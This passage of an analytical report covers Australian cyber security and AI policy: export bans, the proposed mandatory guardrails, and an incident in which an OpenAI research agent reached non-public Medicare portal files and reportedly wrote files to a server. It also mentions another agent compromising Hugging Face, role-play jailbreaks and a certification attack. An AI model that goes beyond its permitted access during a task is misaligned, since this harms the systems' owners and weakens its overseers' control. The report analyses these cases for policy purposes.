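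Nobody raised the alarm when the incident happened. OpenAI said it learned of it in August, while reviewing its models' misaligned activity. On 10 September it emailed a general government mailbox, and the message took five more days to reach ASD's cyber security centre. Albanese announced the incident on 24 September and ordered a review.

The two sides disagree about what the agent did. OpenAI said the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server, a claim that was still under forensic investigation when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) appeared. A day later, Alexander Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived versions of the website's code directed visitors to a part of the service that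 required no login. If so, the agent may have followed the site's directions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the usual sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

Better basic security would probably have stopped the agent, if the archived code is a good guide. The agencies' advice to question whether a system needs to be exposed, and to limit who can reach it, applies to non-public files on a public website. Faster patching would have made no difference in that case, because the site was working as its owners had configured it. If the agent instead found a way past working controls, as Albanese's account implies, whether better basic security would have stopped it depends on how it did so, which neither side has disclosed.

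Better basic security by the government would not have fixed the agent's behaviour. The agent had an ordinary research task, and OpenAI said its models took actions it did not intend. Murray argued at Oxford that software runs with more authority than it needs, which seems true of both the portal and the agent. The portal gave anonymous visitors access to more than the government wanted them to see, and OpenAI gave its agent more freedom on the internet than a question about spending required. Monitoring would also have helped. Ax Sharma, a researcher at Manifold Security, told Coker that organisations should assume they cannot see what their agents are doing unless they have dedicated monitoring tools.

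### Can the basics keep up?

The main objection to Murray's advice is that it asks people to keep pace with machines. An AI can search thousands of programs for flaws all day, and somebody must write, test and install a patch for each flaw it finds. Testing and installation often involve people, approvals and downtime. Some systems have no patches to install. In October 2026, The Queenslander's *‘Take action’: alert as cyber outages set to intensify* described legacy technology as Australia's biggest cyber security weakness. ASD had already told organisations in April to adopt a "daily patching mentality", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Centre adopted report on frontier models' impact on cyber security*. Even organisations that patch daily remain exposed to any flaw that attackers find first.

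Patching quickly can also be dangerous. After the CrowdStrike outage, Murray and Suelette Dreyfus recommended testing and staged releases, which delay a patch for most users. That is compatible with the advice to patch quickly if a staged release takes hours rather than weeks, but a hospital or a power company may need longer to be sure an update is safe.

Murray's argument contains two replies. The first is that defenders can also use AI to find flaws before release, as ASD recommended in April, and developers have the advantage that they can change the code. This reply is strongest for software that somebody still maintains. It does little for abandoned systems, or for organisations that receive many good warnings but have nobody to act on them. The second reply is to build new software with fewer flaws. Organisations would then no longer have to find the classes of vulnerability this covers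 before attackers do, but replacing the software they already run will take years, and the agencies were talking about months.

The objection also overlooks basic measures that, unlike patching, don't depend on speed. Isolating a system, removing unneeded access and requiring a second proof of identity can all limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has discovered yet. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude tried stolen passwords on one internal system after another. Strong authentication and narrow permissions would have made that harder, whatever flaw had let the attackers in. *ASD issues boards with frontier AI cybersecurity guidance* (Gliddon, 2026) reported a similar order of priorities in August: organisations should first secure the systems they expose and reduce their software vulnerabilities, then replace legacy systems and tighten control over identity and access.

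In October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate introduced the ASD Essentials, which build on the Essential Eight, its established set of baseline measures, and extend the advice to modern technology environments. An organisation that had already implemented the Essential Eight would therefore still have work to do.

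## Export bans, guardrails and AI regulation in Australia

Besides strengthening their defences, governments can try to keep the most capable AI away from attackers. The United States tried this in June 2026 by restricting foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Murray argued in The Conversation that month that a blanket export ban on advanced models would probably be counterproductive.

Murray argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed models, and that attackers can make up much of the difference with other tools. Defenders should therefore assume that attackers have comparable AI. If so, a ban takes little from attackers but deprives defenders of tools they need. Murray has declared research funding from Google, whose models such a ban could also cover.

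He compared advanced AI with encryption, exploit kits and cryptocurrency. Encryption protects bank payments but also hides criminals' messages. Exploit kits package working exploits so people with little skill can use them. Cryptocurrency gave ransomware gangs an easy way to collect ransoms. Criminals adopted all three, and defenders had to adapt.

The closest precedent for an export ban is the United States' restriction of strong encryption exports for much of the 1990s. The mathematics was public, so programmers abroad could write their own encryption. The comparison works well for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are online, but less well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off.

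### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's Mythos 5 is especially good at finding software vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is a more limited version that the company had released to the public. The US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to both on national security grounds, according to teiss' *Anthropic's Mythos shutdown highlights growing role of AI export controls*. Daily Friend's *The futility of trying to lock up software* (2026) explains that Anthropic blocked everyone because it could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones. De Boer reports in *Cybersecurity Experts Revolt Against AI Ban That ‘Helps Attackers More Than Defenders’* that both models went offline worldwide on 12 June.

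According to press reports summarised by the Social Cyber Institute, a research group, the government acted because it was worried about what the models could do and about jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its built-in limits. Another reported reason was that Anthropic had given Mythos, without the government's approval, to a South Korean telecommunications company with links to China. Only weeks earlier, a US executive order had expressly stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing requirement.

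The worry about jailbreaking was reasonable. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) described asking Claude Code for a hacking program and being bluntly refused, but he added that people had used role-play to get around such limits since ChatGPT's first days. Anthropic defended its limits as robust compared with those of other widely available models. That could be true even if a determined attacker could still break them.

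The ban appears to have lasted less than three weeks. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI. Here’s why* reports that the controls were imposed "earlier this month" and had already been lifted.

Australia lost access along with everyone else, and the US government had not consulted its Five Eyes or NATO allies. Ten days after the shutdown, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, including the American ones, told defenders that they must use AI because their adversaries already did. *Mythos danger false alarm*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, says the resulting doubts about the United States as a partner are justified. An Australian bank that builds its defences around an American model now has to plan for losing it suddenly. It could choose security tools that can switch to another model, including an open-weight model running on the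 bank's own computers.

### How the premises hold up

In December 2026, the best open-weight models, which came from Chinese companies, were still some months behind the best American ones. In the week of the ban, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls these models comparable.

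Transformer also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyber attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. With so few attempts, the difference means very little. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, their totals would still differ in about four out of five such comparisons. But neither model is open-weight, and Mythos Preview came before the model that Washington restricted. The result therefore shows that an American rival was close to Anthropic, but not how close the downloadable models were.

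Murray's claim that other tools close much of the gap also has support. WIRED's *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* cites researchers who think existing models could already do advanced vulnerability hunting with better supporting software. The 2025 espionage campaign worked this way, combining Claude with standard security tools. But building that software takes skill, so a ban might still hinder less capable attackers.

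It is sensible to plan as if adversaries have comparable AI, because a defence that works against a strong attacker also works against a weaker one. The seL4 proof assumes a powerful attacker for the same reason. The Straits Times reported in October that state-backed hackers were using AI to find weaknesses faster and attack at greater scale, but this doesn't show that their models are as good as the best American ones. A defender loses little by overestimating an attacker, but a government deciding whether to impose a ban needs to know how good attackers' models actually are. If they are worse, a ban could keep better ones out of attackers' hands.

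How much defenders need access to the most advanced models depends on the work they do. In guidance from May, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) said AI could help organisations detect vulnerabilities, respond faster and do less repetitive work by hand. De Boer reports that 76 cyber security veterans thought the US ban weakened defenders while attackers kept similar alternatives, but the Department of Home Affairs had told government bodies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected. Both views can be right, because an organisation that installs patches can manage with an ordinary model, while people who look for unknown flaws in widely used software benefit most from the best one.

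### What a lead of a few months could buy

If open-weight models are six months behind, a restriction could prevent a lot of damage by giving defenders six months to prepare. Suppose a new model can find 1,200 serious flaws in the software that runs banks and power grids, and the people who maintain it can fix 300 a month. With a six-month lead, they finish two months before attackers get an equivalent model. Without a lead, attackers can look for all 1,200 flaws at the start, and 300 are still unfixed after three months.

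Lawfare accepts that a model with strong offensive abilities could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its limits failed. But it rejects export controls because the gap with China narrowed despite three years of tightening restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. That evidence is weak, since the gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions.

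More seriously, a lead helps only if defenders can use the model during that time. The June shutdown took the models away from the people who would have found and fixed the flaws. Attackers with weaker models can also learn from the patches released during the lead. A lead of any length does not help systems whose makers no longer issue patches.

A staged release would avoid the first of these problems by giving the model to selected defenders before everyone else. OpenAI similarly released a cybersecurity model privately in April. When Mythos Preview launched that month, Anthropic's Logan Graham told WIRED that people should prepare for such capabilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months".

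Somebody still has to choose which defenders get access. AI companies currently do this case by case, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that limiting access concentrates power in a few companies while governments underfund measures that would make society more resilient. Murray's premises are strong reasons to oppose a ban like the one in June, but they do not rule out giving defenders, including Australian ones, a short head start.

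### The ten mandatory guardrails

Export controls decide who may use a model. Australia's own debate has mostly been about what organisations must do when they build or use one. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, legal duties for developers and users of high-risk AI. Organisations would have to:

1. Set up and publish a process for accountability, including a strategy for complying with regulation.
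2. Identify and reduce risks.
3. Protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data.
4. Test models and systems, and monitor them once they are in use.
5. Make sure that people can control the system or intervene.
6. Tell people when AI makes decisions, interacts with them or generates content.
7. Let people affected by AI challenge its use or its results.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain.
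9. Keep records that let outsiders assess compliance.
10. Carry out assessments to certify compliance.

Under the proposal, an AI system could count as high-risk because of its use, depending on the severity and extent of foreseeable harm to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups, or to the economy, society and the environment. A program that filters job applications might qualify. The proposal also covered advanced general-purpose models, whatever their intended use, because nobody can foresee all their uses.

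The government suggested three ways to give the guardrails legal force, set out in the announcement that Scimex published:

- Add them to existing laws where needed.
- Pass a framework law that defines them once and adapts existing laws to apply them.
- Pass a single AI law for the whole economy, such as an Australian AI Act.

Adding duties to existing laws uses regulators who already know their industries, but it can leave gaps. A single Act could close those gaps, but it might duplicate other laws and take longer. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, pointed out that the EU had started work on its rules more than five years earlier.

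Experts disagreed about whether the duties would change what organisations do. Shaanan Cohney, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, thought they were so general that companies would hire auditors to tick boxes. Paul Salmon of the University of the Sunshine Coast asked what criteria would show that an organisation had complied. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland was more concerned about who would have to comply, and wanted obligations on the developers of the most advanced models, since Australian businesses have little practical control over a system they can't inspect.

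### The turn to existing law

By March 2025 the government had suspended its plan for the guardrails, and the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia warned of risks to safety and rights, according to CFOtech Australia. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing law instead. Some of that law applies to AI. For example, Nataliya Ilyushina of RMIT University told Scimex that a system that makes things up may breach the consumer law requirement that products be fit for purpose.

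Walsh criticised this approach in a speech at the National Press Club, accusing the government of failing to regulate AI's harms adequately and of letting large technology companies dominate the debate (Information Age, *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms*). The public appears to favour more regulation. ABC News (2026) cited a survey in which 81% of Australians supported stronger rules for how organisations use AI, and 68% worried about losing control over decisions AI made for them.

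The Plan also created an AI Safety Institute. Weatherall (2026) reports in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, called it "a national testing capability" in July 2026. Charlton warned that powerful models were already cheating and deceiving in ways their creators never intended. Weatherall wanted the government to be more ambitious, and Walsh told ABC News that the institute would have to choose its priorities carefully because its resources were modest.

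Testing can reveal dangerous behaviour, but it does not oblige a developer to correct it. The guardrails would have made testing and risk reduction legal duties. Without those duties, an institute depends on developers' cooperation or on other regulators' existing powers.

### After the Medicare incident

The Medicare incident, in which an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a government statistics portal, put that approach under pressure. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response and ordered a review, Coker reported. On the day of the announcement, experts called for urgent regulation in The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026). A week later, VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) raised the question of liability.

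Existing law may not settle that question easily. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how criminal and privacy law might apply to such cases, including the July incident in which another OpenAI agent compromised the AI company Hugging Face. Under the federal Criminal Code, a person commits an offence if they intentionally access restricted data knowing that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a human or a company had that intention and knowledge. The data must also be protected by an access control system, which may be hard to prove if the portal directed visitors to a service without a login, as archived code suggests. Privacy law is also of little use, because investigators found no evidence that the agent saw personal information.

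The guardrails' duty to monitor systems might have led OpenAI to discover the incident before August, if that duty covered an agent the company was using for its own research. The duty to reduce risks might have limited what the agent could do online. But Australia would have had to enforce both duties against an American company, and none of the ten guardrails expressly requires a developer to report an incident to the government. A separate reporting rule would have dealt more directly with the delay in telling Australia.

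VicNews' *Could an 'Australian AI' protect us from being hacked?* (2026) reports that some people called for Australia to develop its own models. Doing so might reduce the harm from another American export ban, but it would not stop a foreign agent from reaching an exposed Australian website.

No law is known to have made the ten guardrails binding since the incident. As of early December 2026, Australia therefore still appears to rely on existing law, the AI Safety Institute and official advice, such as *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations* from ASD's ACSC.

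### Where Murray's research bears on the guardrails

Murray has made no known statement under his own name on the guardrails, the National AI Plan or the Medicare incident. His research is relevant to several of the guardrails, but the links drawn here are this report's analysis and do not show whether he would support making the guardrails law.

Murray's research is most closely linked to AI regulation through testing. Salmon objected that a law that simply requires a model to be tested leaves open what counts as passing. Murray's robustness certifier is an example of a precise answer. It specifies the property, the distance and the share of answers that meet both, so an assessor could check the claim. Without a specification of good behaviour, a testing duty for language models would have to rely on samples and narrower properties.

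His rounding-error attack, which relied on altered weights, also matters for certification. A company seeking approval chooses its network's weights and has an incentive to choose ones that pass. An assessor should therefore assume that the company may have designed the network to pass, and check that the certificate holds on the computers that will run it.

The duty to protect AI systems is closer to Murray's work on seL4. A verified kernel can confine an agent to the files and connections it needs, whatever the agent tries to do, because the proof is about the kernel and doesn't depend on predicting the agent's behaviour. But such a kernel would not have helped with the Medicare portal if OpenAI had allowed the agent to use the open web and the portal had let anonymous visitors in.

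Sharing information along the supply chain would help buyers understand the conditions under which a proof holds. If a supplier tells a hospital only that its seL4 system is "verified", the hospital may enable device interrupts and lose the information flow guarantee without noticing.
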